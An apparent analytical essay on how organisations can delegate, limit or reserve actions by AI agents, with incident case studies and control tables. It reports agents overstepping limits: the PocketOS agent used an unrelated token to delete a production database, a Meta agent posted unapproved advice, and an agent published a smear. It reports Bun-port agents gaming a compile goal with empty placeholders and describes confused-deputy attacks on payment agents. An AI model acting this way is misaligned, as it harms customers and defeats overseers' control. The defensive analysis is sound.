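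Amazon may be right about the role and the newspaper right about the agent, because an agent can choose a destructive action that a role allows. Amazon doesn't deny in its reply that Kiro took the action. It argues that a person could have done the same damage, which is a good reason to fix the permissions, and Amazon did so.

According to Amazon, whoever configured the role granted the authority. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the tools had operator-level permissions and that no second person had to review what they did. Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts, according to Amazon's statement in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. This safeguard works only if people read the requests. Amazon had also encouraged engineers to use the tool, with a leadership goal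 of 80% weekly use, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

Customers in that region could not use Cost Explorer for some hours, and neither side mentions any permanent data loss. Amazon later added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. In its statement, Amazon does not specify whether a second person must review each action or only the grant of access, or whether the rule covers agents.

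According to the Financial Times, Amazon introduced a more drastic rule in March after outages on its shopping site. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* and others repeated the report. Amazon denied to Fortune (2026) that it had introduced new approval requirements. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, it said, an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

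The newspaper had seen internal documents, including an early version of one that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents and a later version that didn't. Treadwell may have announced a rule that Amazon never adopted, or the two sides may mean different things by a requirement. The rule shouldn't be cited as Amazon's policy until someone produces its text. It would also be an odd rule, because it depends on how an engineer produced a change. It would require a senior engineer for a one-word correction to a help page if an agent suggested it, but not for a junior engineer's handwritten change to the payment system.

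### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of PocketOS's production database in a post, and Railway, which hosted the database, published its own account of the incident.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane writes that Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a rehearsal copy of the live system, when it hit a credential mismatch. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete, in nine seconds, the Railway storage volume that held the production database.

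PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, not to delete databases, and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. The agent could do so because the token worked across the whole account. Crane complains that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, though he concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make this choice obvious. Both have a point. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But most of the limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works rather than what it can do, so a token for managing domains in production could presumably still have deleted the production database.

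Railway stored volume backups with the volume, so the deletion also removed the backups from view, and the newest one Crane could reach was three months old. On Saturday morning customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

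Railway keeps separate offsite backups in case of disaster, and Abdelwahab and Tom's Hardware both report that PocketOS got all its data back. The recovery did not undo the disruption to PocketOS's customers that Saturday. PocketOS was also lucky, because it didn't know about the backup and had no reason to count on it. Another customer lost a volume through the same interface on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through the dashboard.

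Railway had thus protected the route that people used but not the one that programs used. By 1 May it had extended the 48-hour period to both. Abdelwahab states the principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast", which is good advice for any system an agent can reach. The delay would have saved PocketOS, since Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes. A firm that suffered the same deletion on a Friday afternoon and discovered it on Monday, after the 48 hours had run out, would need a longer period, such as Replit's seven days.

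Crane also asks for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a message to somebody's phone. His project's instructions already prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them, and he concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". Replit, Amazon and Railway evidently agreed, since their main fixes changed what an agent could reach, who checked its access, or how long a deletion took to become final.

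### Who signs for a change to the Linux kernel

Limiting agents' access reduces the damage they can do but doesn't determine who answers for the code they write. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, has one of the clearest rules on this, partly because it already had a procedure to build on.

Everyone who submits a change to the Linux kernel adds a "Signed-off-by" line with their name. The line certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* prohibits AI agents from adding this line, because only a human can legally certify the statement. The person who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the licence, sign it off and take full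 responsibility for it.

A separate line, "Assisted-by", discloses that an AI tool helped, which gives other developers some information about how the code was produced. The sign-off identifies whom to ask when the code fails, and the signer's responsibility stays the same however much AI help is disclosed.

The policy grew out of a discussion at the kernel's 2025 Maintainers Summit and shipped with Linux 7.0. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* reports that Sasha Levin, the developer who pushed for it, promised to write the rule down but did not commit to enforcing it. Enforcement would be difficult because the standard tool for recording changes adds a sign-off when the user types a single option, which an agent could do as easily as a person. A signature also can't prove that the signer read the code, but it removes the excuse that somebody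 else was responsible, which may make careful reading more likely.

The Assisted-by disclosure line has proved more contentious. In July 2026, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* circulated a proposal to replace the model's name and version with "LLM", for large language model. Christian Brauner, who wrote it, objected that naming models gave software companies free advertising and gave reviewers little information. Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the Assisted-by lines. Another developer suggested recording what the model had done, such as design or tests, which would be more useful to a reviewer than its brand. None of this affected the sign-off, so a named person would still answer for each change even if every Assisted-by line were removed.

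An ordinary company can copy this rule cheaply, and it will work as long as the people who sign have time to read.

### When agents write more than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

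Among 564 developers with at least three active months, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month by April 2026, 2.09 times the 21.2 in early 2025. Not all of the rise was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month, and their preferred estimate of AI's effect was a 1.46-fold increase, though developers had chosen when to adopt the tools.

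The usual warning signs changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts declined slightly. A manager who looked only at those numbers would conclude that the company had doubled its output with almost no downside.

Review had changed a great deal, however. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. If the shares and totals cover the same periods, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

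Developers revert a change when somebody notices that it is wrong, so a stable revert rate doesn't account for faults that nobody has found yet, or for code that works but that no one at the firm understands. He and colleagues read their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out problems that develop more slowly. That seems right, and under the exposure test it means the company has good evidence about its ordinary errors but little about its worst one.

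The company is not unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers across 224 organisations were writing fewer comments per thousand lines on every type of pull request, whether or not AI had helped to write it. AI-assisted changes received less review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone but the contributor.

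Firms could slow coding agents to the pace of their human reviewers, and probably should for code that moves money or handles personal data. For other code, they could instead admit that some changes go unread and find out how much of the checking can be left to tests.

### The Bun port: letting tests do most of the checking

The strongest case for relying on tests comes from Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents to translate all 535,496 lines of its code from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the job took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at list prices. He estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used, so he had a stake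 in the result.

About 64 copies of the Claude model worked at once at the peak. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning. Sumner watched the loops and, when he found a recurring fault, changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

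He needed to, because early on, agents sharing one copy of the code ran commands that interfered with each other's uncommitted work. Later, when he asked them to make the code compile, they replaced the troublesome functions with empty placeholders. This met the goal as worded but was useless, so he had the reviewers reject such workarounds.

The finished change added just over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, a person would need about 2,000 hours to read them, roughly a working year. Sumner read a good deal of the code himself but relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which on one platform alone numbered more than 60,000 and made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. He merged the change on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

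By July the team knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, and had fixed them all. One got past the many tests because the affected feature broke only in the version that customers receive. In Zig, a certain kind of check always runs the code inside it, but the nearest equivalent in Rust is removed from the customers' version, along with any useful work placed inside it. Another fault cut the number of long file names the program could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

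Nineteen known faults in a million lines is a good result, but Bun had advantages that most projects lack. The old program already did the right thing in nearly every case, so the agents could aim to reproduce its behaviour. The tests existed before the agents started and didn't depend on the language the program was written in. At the company that He and colleagues studied, much of the new work was on features, which had no earlier version to reproduce. If an agent misunderstands what a feature should do and then writes the tests for it, the tests will probably repeat the misunderstanding.

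Sumner also treated merging and releasing as separate decisions. In May he was confident enough to merge the code but not to publish an official version. However, Anthropic began shipping the new Bun to Claude Code users on 17 June. Willison (2026) inspected his copy in July and found the number of a Bun version that the project had not yet officially released. This was a sensible way to try the code in a product that Anthropic could update itself, but it meant that the new Bun had in effect been released to Claude Code's users.

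The Bun example therefore supports delegating a large merge when independent tests define the right behaviour and a person can still stop the merged code from reaching customers. It doesn't support letting agents delete data or issue credentials, because a test might reveal the fault only after the loss.

### Which code actions to delegate, limit or reserve

In the table, *limit* means the agent may act alone within a restriction it cannot change. The ratings suit a firm with working tests and backups, and a firm without them should move most rows one step towards *reserve*.

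| Action | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Draft code in an isolated copy | Delegate | The firm can discard a bad draft, provided no live credentials are within the agent's reach |
| Run existing tests and automated reviews | Delegate | A failure costs minutes |
| Change the tests or the rules for merging | Reserve | The agent would be setting the standard for its own work |
| Merge code that does not go live automatically | Delegate if independent tests cover it; otherwise limit to small changes | A revert undoes it |
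| Deploy code, including any merge that deploys | Limit to a small share of users first, with a tested rollback | Customers bear the fault until someone stops it |
| Roll back to the previous version | Limit to versions that still work with the current data | It is usually the quickest remedy, but old code can fail on new data |
| Add a column or table to a live database | Limit, with a rehearsal on a copy | Old code can normally ignore the addition |
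| Remove or rewrite live data in a migration | Reserve | A code rollback does not bring the data back |
| Delete a database, volume or backup | Reserve; limit only if deletion is delayed for longer than the firm might take to notice | One command can cause the whole loss |
| Replace or cancel a credential | Limit to credentials whose users the firm has listed | A mistake interrupts service, but waiting can leave a leaked secret usable |
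| Create a credential or widen access | Reserve | It can defeat every other limit in the table |
| Publish a release to outside users | Reserve | The firm cannot recall copies that others have installed |

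## Publishing and sending statements in the organisation's name

A statement is harder to take back than a code change, because readers may already have believed or acted on it. An organisation should therefore let an agent publish or send something unattended only if the worst error would be trivial, or if software can first check the content against the organisation's own records.

### Why a correction is not a rollback

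A correction usually reaches fewer people than the error did. Suppose a shop wrongly tells 18,000 customers by email that it has cancelled their orders. If 60% open the email, 10,800 people read the false notice. If 60% of those people then open the correction, the other 4,320 miss it. The shop can at least email everyone who was sent the error, whereas a newspaper has no way to contact people who picked up a copy in a café.

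Some readers act before a correction arrives. A customer wrongly told that her order is cancelled may buy the same thing elsewhere within minutes. The harm from a wrong statement therefore depends on how quickly people act on it as well as on how long it stays up.

People act on an organisation's statement partly because of the name on it, which they take to mean that somebody will stand behind it. National Law Review's *AI Agents In the Workplace* describes agents that write to staff from a company address with a corporate signature, and advises employers to consider whether such a message could bind the company to granting a period of leave. Giving an agent a human name may also weaken internal checks. At firms that already had "AI employees", managers monitored a document 16% less intensively when it came from a named AI team member than when it came from an unnamed tool, according to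 the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy.

### Sorting statements by who relies on them

The treatments below apply to release. An agent can draft any of these texts.

| Statement | What people do in reliance on it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Internal post | Colleagues may follow its instructions | Delegate, unless it advises a change to live systems or to access |
| Routine customer message | Customers wait, complain or buy elsewhere | Limit to facts that match the firm's records, sent in batches |
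| Price | Customers place orders | Limit to a band around the last approved price |
| News article | Readers believe it and other outlets repeat it | Reserve |
| Paid report | The client bases decisions on it | Reserve |
| Scholarly paper | Other researchers cite it and build on it | Reserve |
| Court filing | A judge may rule on the strength of it | Reserve |

A message can do serious harm even when its audience is small. In March 2026 an engineer at Meta asked an AI agent to help analyse a post on an internal forum. The agent wrote a response and posted it without asking anyone. One colleague acted on it, and within minutes engineers could see large amounts of company and user data that they were not authorised to see. The exposure lasted two hours, and Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity level. This account comes from *When AI agents go rogue* (Cressler, 2026), a blog post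 that relies on a TechCrunch report and promotes approval software made by Agno.

Nobody had checked the post or put their name to it, and the users whose data became visible bore the risk. Cressler argues that a single confirmation prompt would have prevented the exposure. The prompt would have let the engineer stop the post, but the engineer might have found the advice plausible and approved it. There should also have been a check when the colleague changed who could see the data, because an organisation should not fully delegate the decision to widen access, whoever suggests it.

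### False refunds and an 85% discount

Entrepreneur's *Who’s at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* relays two cases that Leeron Walter, a vice president at Teramind, described to Bloomberg. The article names neither company involved. Teramind sells employee-monitoring software, so Walter has a commercial interest in such stories. Both cases are plausible, but the only evidence for them is his account.

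In the first case, an employee of a major US retailer used AI to automate customer emails. Because of a mistake in its instructions, the bot sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. The messages went out in the retailer's name, apparently without anyone reading them first, and its service staff then had to handle thousands of requests.

A person reading the drafts might not have caught the mistake, because a false refund notice looks the same as a true one. The process lacked a check against the order record. If the mailing system releases a refund notice only when the payment system shows a refund for that order, a bad instruction cannot produce 18,000 false notices. Software does this check better than a person, and for every message.

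In the second case, a marketing employee at a US consumer electronics company used AI to set and post prices. A mistake in the prompt put a flagship device on sale at an 85% discount for three hours. More than 700 customers ordered it, and the customer-service team spent weeks dealing with the aftermath. Entrepreneur does not report the price or whether the company honoured the orders. If the device normally sold for $900, honouring 700 orders would have cost the company $535,500 in revenue. If the shop's software had refused any price more than 20% below the last approved one, nobody could have ordered at the wrong price.

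A chatbot needs the same limit, because it can make an offer mid-conversation. A British business owner claimed on Reddit that a customer had persuaded his chatbot to raise a discount from 25% to 80% on an order of more than £8,000, and then threatened to sue when he tried to cancel. Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* repeats the unverified claim. The threat is credible, since a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented, as Manatt's *AI Gone Wild* recounts.

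### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

Deloitte Australia wrote the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) for about A$440,000. The review examined a system that automates penalties for people on welfare. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited works that did not exist. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) reports that the review also quoted, as part of a Federal Court judgment, two paragraphs the judge never wrote.

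Deloitte explained how this happened in a letter that the Department of Finance later released. The client had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used AI to shorten a summary of the court case and to "complete and format" the citations. They gave the tool their source list and draft citations and told it to complete them according to a style guide. Deloitte's reviewers corrected some of the resulting errors but missed others.

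The last step, completing the footnotes, was the dangerous one, because asking a language model to complete a citation can lead it to make up whatever is missing. Staff who had spent months on the analysis probably regarded the footnotes as tidying up.

Rudge concluded that nobody could trust the recommendations, because AI had done the core analysis. Deloitte replied that the corrections did not affect its findings, and the department left the recommendations unchanged. Deloitte's letter gives its position some support by tracing the false citations to the publishing stage. But at least one error went beyond formatting. In a query among the papers released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, a journalist pointed out that the report cited an article by Terry Carney under the wrong title. The report used it to justify a principle of software design, but the article argued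 against excessive conditions on welfare. An error like that gives a client good reason to question the other citations.

Deloitte had put its name to the report, and its own team had checked it. The department demanded back the final instalment of A$97,587.11, and Deloitte agreed to repay it. This was a little over a fifth of the fee, and taxpayers paid the rest. The department also complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI caused the errors, although Deloitte had told the Department of Finance. Deloitte (2025) apologised in an October 2025 letter signed by its chief executive, who accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

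The corrected report appeared on 3 October, six weeks after the journalist's query. Deloitte's chief risk officer had directed a comprehensive review of it, but the department had to post another corrected version in February 2026.

### Errors in the news

On 18 May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* carried a summer guide with a list of 15 books to read. Melissa Bell, chief executive of the newspaper's owner, said in an apology that ten of the titles and descriptions were false (quoted in Belshaw, *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*). A freelance writer for King Features, the syndicator that supplied the guide to the *Sun-Times* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, had used AI for the list and hadn't checked it (Bauder, 2025, *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*).

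Each party relied on the one before it. An executive at the newspaper's owner told 404 Media that nobody there had reviewed the guide because they assumed King Features had an editorial process. Bauder reported that it was unclear who at King Features was responsible for editing the writer's work. Yet Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) reports that the cover carried the *Sun-Times* name and nothing to show that the guide was licensed. Readers therefore had reason to believe that the newspaper vouched for its contents.

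The writer lost his work with King Features, and the *Sun-Times* did not charge print subscribers for that edition, as eWeek reported. Both newspapers removed the guide from their digital editions but could do nothing about the printed copies. An organisation that buys text from a supplier needs to find out who checked it, check it itself, or label it clearly as someone else's work. With a label alone, readers would have known who was responsible, but the guide would still have included invented books.

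In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published a blog post accusing Scott Shambaugh of prejudice and gatekeeping. Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, had turned down the agent's code contribution. By his account, the agent's operator later came forward anonymously and said they had neither ordered the post nor read it before it was published. The post damaged Shambaugh's reputation, and he could not identify anyone to hold to account.

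The technology site Ars Technica then covered the dispute in an article that attributed to Shambaugh sentences he had never said or written. A reporter had used AI tools while preparing the article, and took the blame for not checking the quotations against the original. The site retracted the article and its editor apologised. Shambaugh therefore had an identifiable publisher that admitted its error, which the agent's operator had not given him.

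### Rules that tie a text to a person

Scholarly publishing and the courts both require a person to take responsibility for a text before anyone relies on it. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, has held since 2023 that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors rules out AI authors for much the same reason. It requires every author to agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, and to know which co-authors are responsible for which other parts.

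Authors can still use AI under these rules if they disclose it, as Linux kernel contributors can. The rules establish in advance who has to explain an invented reference, though they provide no way to detect one.

Lawyers face stricter consequences. In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules requires a lawyer (or a party without one) to sign every filing. By signing, that person certifies, among other things, that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to their use of AI and lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task.

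Courts have been less flexible about citations. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for relying on cases that ChatGPT had invented. In September 2025 a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free* because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He had drafted the brief himself, used ChatGPT to improve the writing and checked the result for errors with other AI programs, but had not reread it before filing. As at Deloitte, the false material entered during editing. The court held that a lawyer must personally read and verify every citation.

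Some judges now think fines are too weak. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama disqualified three lawyers from *Johnson v. Dunn* and publicly reprimanded them. One had added citations from ChatGPT to two motions, and another had signed the motions without checking the additions.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It held several hundred decisions by the end of 2025. The number of filings containing such material must be higher, since the database includes only those that a court noticed and discussed. The duty to verify has not prevented the problem, but it does allow the court to sanction the person who failed to check.

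### What a signatory should check

Whoever releases a reserved text should open every source it cites and check that the source exists under the stated author, title and date, and that it contains a passage supporting the sentence that cites it. The Carney citation failed both checks. At five minutes each, 100 references take a little over eight hours, and that much staff time costs far less than a repayment of nearly A$100,000.

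Checking a few of the references is not enough. If 10 of the 100 are invented, someone who checks 10 at random has about a one in three chance of missing all the invented ones. If the sample includes an invented reference, the signatory has to check the rest anyway.

A person should compare each quotation word for word with the original document or recording. Checking it with a second AI program is not enough, as the lawyer in *Noland* discovered. A tool can save time by finding the passage, but the person still needs to check it in the source itself.

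The signatory should trace each figure to its source, confirm its unit and date, and repeat any calculation. Someone checking the arithmetic behind a percentage can easily overlook that it describes a different year.

The signatory should be most suspicious of statements about named people, and should ask what evidence supports each damaging claim and whether the person has had a chance to reply. A minute of checking would probably have stopped the post about Shambaugh, which was based largely on an agent's guesses about why he had turned it down.

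All of this checking has to happen on the version that goes out. If a person or program edits the text afterwards, the signatory should compare the two versions and check the changes. Several specialists may need to check different parts of a large report, but one person should still confirm that they have covered all of it.

### Messages that nobody needs to read first

Applying these checks to everything an organisation sends would take too much time for too little benefit. Reading 18,000 customer emails at 30 seconds each would take 150 hours, and most would be dispatch notices. If one is wrong, the customer writes in and the firm apologises. In July 2026 an AI tool at Who Gives A Crap, an Australian company that sells toilet paper by subscription, wrongly told a customer that the price was about to double, according to CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent*. Some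 people mocked the company, but a firm can withstand many mistakes like that.

This counterargument is right about most messages, but it assumes that mistakes are few and messages stay trivial. Inside Retail's *Why retailers can’t escape responsibility for AI chatbots* warns that even minor pricing errors create legal exposure when a chatbot repeats them at scale. It also describes an assistant at the hardware chain Bunnings that gave step-by-step instructions for replacing the plug on an extension cord, which is illegal in Queensland without a licence. The assistant answered ordinary shopping questions through the same channel, so a firm that classified the whole channel as low-reliance would have missed the danger. Firms should restrict the subjects an agent may discuss, and send questions about electrical work, medicines or legal rights to approved text or to a person.

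For the remaining messages, checking a sample is enough if the firm holds the batch until someone has compared the sample with the records. Suppose the retailer had sent its emails in batches of 200, and an employee had checked 20 from the first batch before any went out. If the faulty instruction affected every message, she would have found the error in the first one she read, and no customer would have received a false notice.

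Rare faults are harder to find by checking a random sample of messages. If an instruction goes wrong only for customers with part-delivered orders, and they make up 1% of the list, a random sample of 20 messages has only an 18% chance of including at least one of theirs. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 messages. Checking a few messages from each type of order takes much less work, but it covers only the types that someone has thought to list.

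## Paying, refunding and allocating money

Payments are easier to automate safely than published statements, because software can check an amount against an order and stop payments at a fixed total. An organisation can let an agent handle most of the payment process, as long as no single agent controls every step from the request to the money leaving the account.

### From request to reconciliation

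Suppose the retailer from the earlier examples needs 400 chairs at $120 each. A store manager requests them, and the purchasing department issues an order for $48,000. The supplier delivers 380 chairs but sends an invoice for all 400.

Software then compares the invoice with the order and the warehouse's delivery record, a check that accountants call a three-way match. The invoice agrees with the order but not with the delivery, so the retailer disputes $2,400 and submits $45,600 for approval. An agent can do this well, including reading invoices in dozens of layouts, as long as it cannot edit the order or the delivery record.

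The approver needs a *delegated limit*, the largest amount they may approve on the organisation's behalf. At this retailer a store manager may approve up to $5,000 and the head of purchasing up to $50,000, so the head of purchasing must approve the $45,600 bill for the chairs. The limit should apply to the total owed to one supplier over a month or so. Otherwise a store manager could split the bill into ten invoices of $4,560 and approve them all. An agent whose goal is to clear invoices quickly might split bills too, because small invoices don't have to wait.

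After someone approves a payment, the payment system releases it to the bank. The next morning, someone reconciles the accounts by comparing the bank's statement with the list of approved payments. Reconciliation can't prevent a wrong payment, but it shortens the time a fault can continue.

Separation of duties applies at each of these steps.

| Step | What an agent may do | What it must not also control | What gets through if it does |
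|---|---|---|---|
| Set up or change a supplier | Collect the documents | The bank details on record | Payments to a forged account |
| Order | Draft the order | The delivery record | Bills for goods that never came |
| Match | Compare the records and flag differences | Any of the records it compares | An invoice that agrees with an altered order |
| Approve | Pass small, fully matched invoices under a rule that a person set | The rule, or the preparation of the payment | The preparer's own mistakes |
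| Release | Send approved payments under a cap | The approval or the cap | Payments that nobody approved |
| Reconcile | Compare the statement with the approvals | The payment log | Losses that nobody notices |

### When one agent prepares, approves and releases

An agent that misreads $4,560.00 as $456,000 while preparing a payment will probably approve the wrong amount too, because it relies on the same misreading. It then releases the money and records the same amount in the log, so the log shows no discrepancy.

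Dividing the work among several agents solves part of the problem. If each has its own credentials, a thief who steals the preparing agent's token cannot release money with it. But if all the agents read the same altered supplier record, they will all accept the wrong account, as the finance manager did in the forged-invoice case. At least one step needs to use information that the earlier steps could not have changed.

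In the procurement scenario from guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, an attacker who controls a minor tool gets payments approved because the procurement agent has far more authority than it needs. The organisation reviews the agent's permissions only at deployment, and other agents gradually come to rely on its output. The attacker uses the tool to send the agent carefully worded requests, which it carries out with its own permissions. The contract and payment systems accept them because they come from a trusted agent. Security specialists call an agent misused in this way a "confused deputy". The audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

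If the compromised tool only tracked parcels and the agent could only match invoices, the same attacker could do much less. A false delivery record might lead the retailer to pay for chairs that had not arrived, but the attacker could not add a supplier, approve an invoice or rewrite a contract.

In another of the guidance's scenarios, a customer-support agent keeps relying on permissions it received at start-up. An attacker who compromises its scheduling software uses those stale permissions, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The payment system should therefore check an agent's permission for every payment. The guidance also recommends giving an agent credentials for a privileged action only when it needs them.

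According to the guidance, when payment approval is split among planning, retrieval and execution agents, fragmented logs can hide which agent caused an error. Attaching the order number, match result and approver's name to each payment would make such errors much easier to trace.

### Why small refunds need a running total

A limit on the size of each payment does little without a limit on the number of payments. Suppose an online shop makes about 200 refunds a day averaging $40, or $8,000 in all, and its agent may refund up to $100 without approval. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, a fault causes the agent to start issuing 300 refunds an hour, each for $95, to customers who have returned nothing. By 6 a.m. on Monday, it has paid out $1.71 million in 18,000 refunds, all within the $100 limit.

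A cap of $12,000 in any 24 hours would allow for a day 50% busier than usual and limit the weekend's loss to $36,000.

The shop also needs a running total of refunds for each customer. Someone who discovers which wording gets a refund could claim $95 forty times and collect $3,800 while staying well below the daily cap. A limit of $200 per customer per month would stop the third claim. If that were the only limit, a fraudster with 500 false accounts could still take $95,000. The daily cap would spread the theft over at least eight days, by which time whoever reconciles the accounts should have noticed.

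These caps will sometimes hold up legitimate refunds, most likely just after Christmas, and a person will have to raise them for a few days. They must also apply to the combined refunds from every channel. If the website, the app and the telephone line each have an agent with its own $12,000 daily cap, the shop could refund up to $36,000 a day.

### How a loop pays the same bill twice

An agent can also pay a genuine bill twice if it retries until something works, which is sensible when fixing code but not when paying people. Say it asks the bank to send the chair supplier $45,600. The bank does so, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. After thirty seconds the software reports a timeout, which means only that no answer came. If the loop treats the timeout as a failed payment, it tries again and the bank sends another $45,600.

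A unique payment reference, which programmers call an idempotency key, prevents duplicate payments. The retailer's payment system creates the reference once, when somebody approves the invoice, and sends it with every attempt. The bank or payment processor stores the reference with the result. If the same reference arrives again, the bank or processor returns the stored result and moves no money, so five attempts produce one payment.

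This works only if the retry carries the original reference. An agent that writes each request from scratch may well attach a new one, and the bank would then treat the retry as a new payment. Ordinary software should therefore create and store the reference. Some processors also delete references after about a day, so the retailer should check whether the original payment went through before making a late retry.

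A payment reference won't prevent a second payment if the same invoice enters the system twice, once by email as INV-1042 and once by post as INV 1042. The three-way match should catch the duplicate, because the retailer has already paid for all 380 chairs.

The retailer makes ten payments an hour, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, which comes to 20,000 payments a year. If one request in a thousand timed out after the bank had paid, careless retries would produce 20 duplicates a year. Most suppliers would return the money or credit it against the next bill, but the retailer would lose money if a supplier went bankrupt first.

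### A limit that a broker may automate but not give away

US law requires stockbrokers to build limits like these. In November 2010, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule it later enforced against Knight Capital. The rule, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker with access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to reject certain orders before they reach the market, including orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset total, orders of an abnormal price or size, and orders that look like duplicates.

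The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a broker may use risk software from an exchange or another outside firm, provided that the firm is independent of the customer whose orders it checks. But the broker must be able to monitor the controls directly, and only the broker may adjust them. The broker cannot simply take the supplier's word that the controls work, and it should be ready to show why it chose each threshold.

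The staff also say that manual checks are enough for an order that people handle by hand throughout, such as one that a floor broker takes by telephone, writes on a paper ticket and trades in person. Once any electronic system helps to execute the trade, the broker needs automated checks. For nearly all modern trading, then, the SEC requires software to enforce the limits that people are responsible for choosing.

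The rule has one narrow exception, which lets a broker sign over certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the end client better. It doesn't cover the financial limits, and the broker keeps overall responsibility even for the checks it has signed over. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary by the body that supervises US brokers, reports that some firms have nonetheless let a trading venue set their financial thresholds unilaterally. It also criticises thresholds set at unreasonable levels, since a limit that is too high offers no protection. It adds that temporary changes should revert to the old value, so the online shop would need to restore its usual limit in January.

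A retailer is not subject to this rule but can copy it by having its finance director approve any change to the caps. An agent could reasonably propose a new cap based on past sales, since a person would still have to approve it.

### Citibank's three approvers

On 11 August 2020, three people at Citibank approved a payment that none of them meant to make, according to the Second Circuit's appeal ruling in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022). Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. That day it intended to pass on some interest, but it also sent the lenders the outstanding principal, about $894 million of its own money, three years before the loan was due.

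Some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a new one, and Revlon had decided to pay everyone the interest owed so far. The easiest way to do this in Citibank's software, Flexcube, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and to send the principal to a "wash account", which keeps the money inside the bank. Unless staff overrode the default, the software would send the principal to the lenders.

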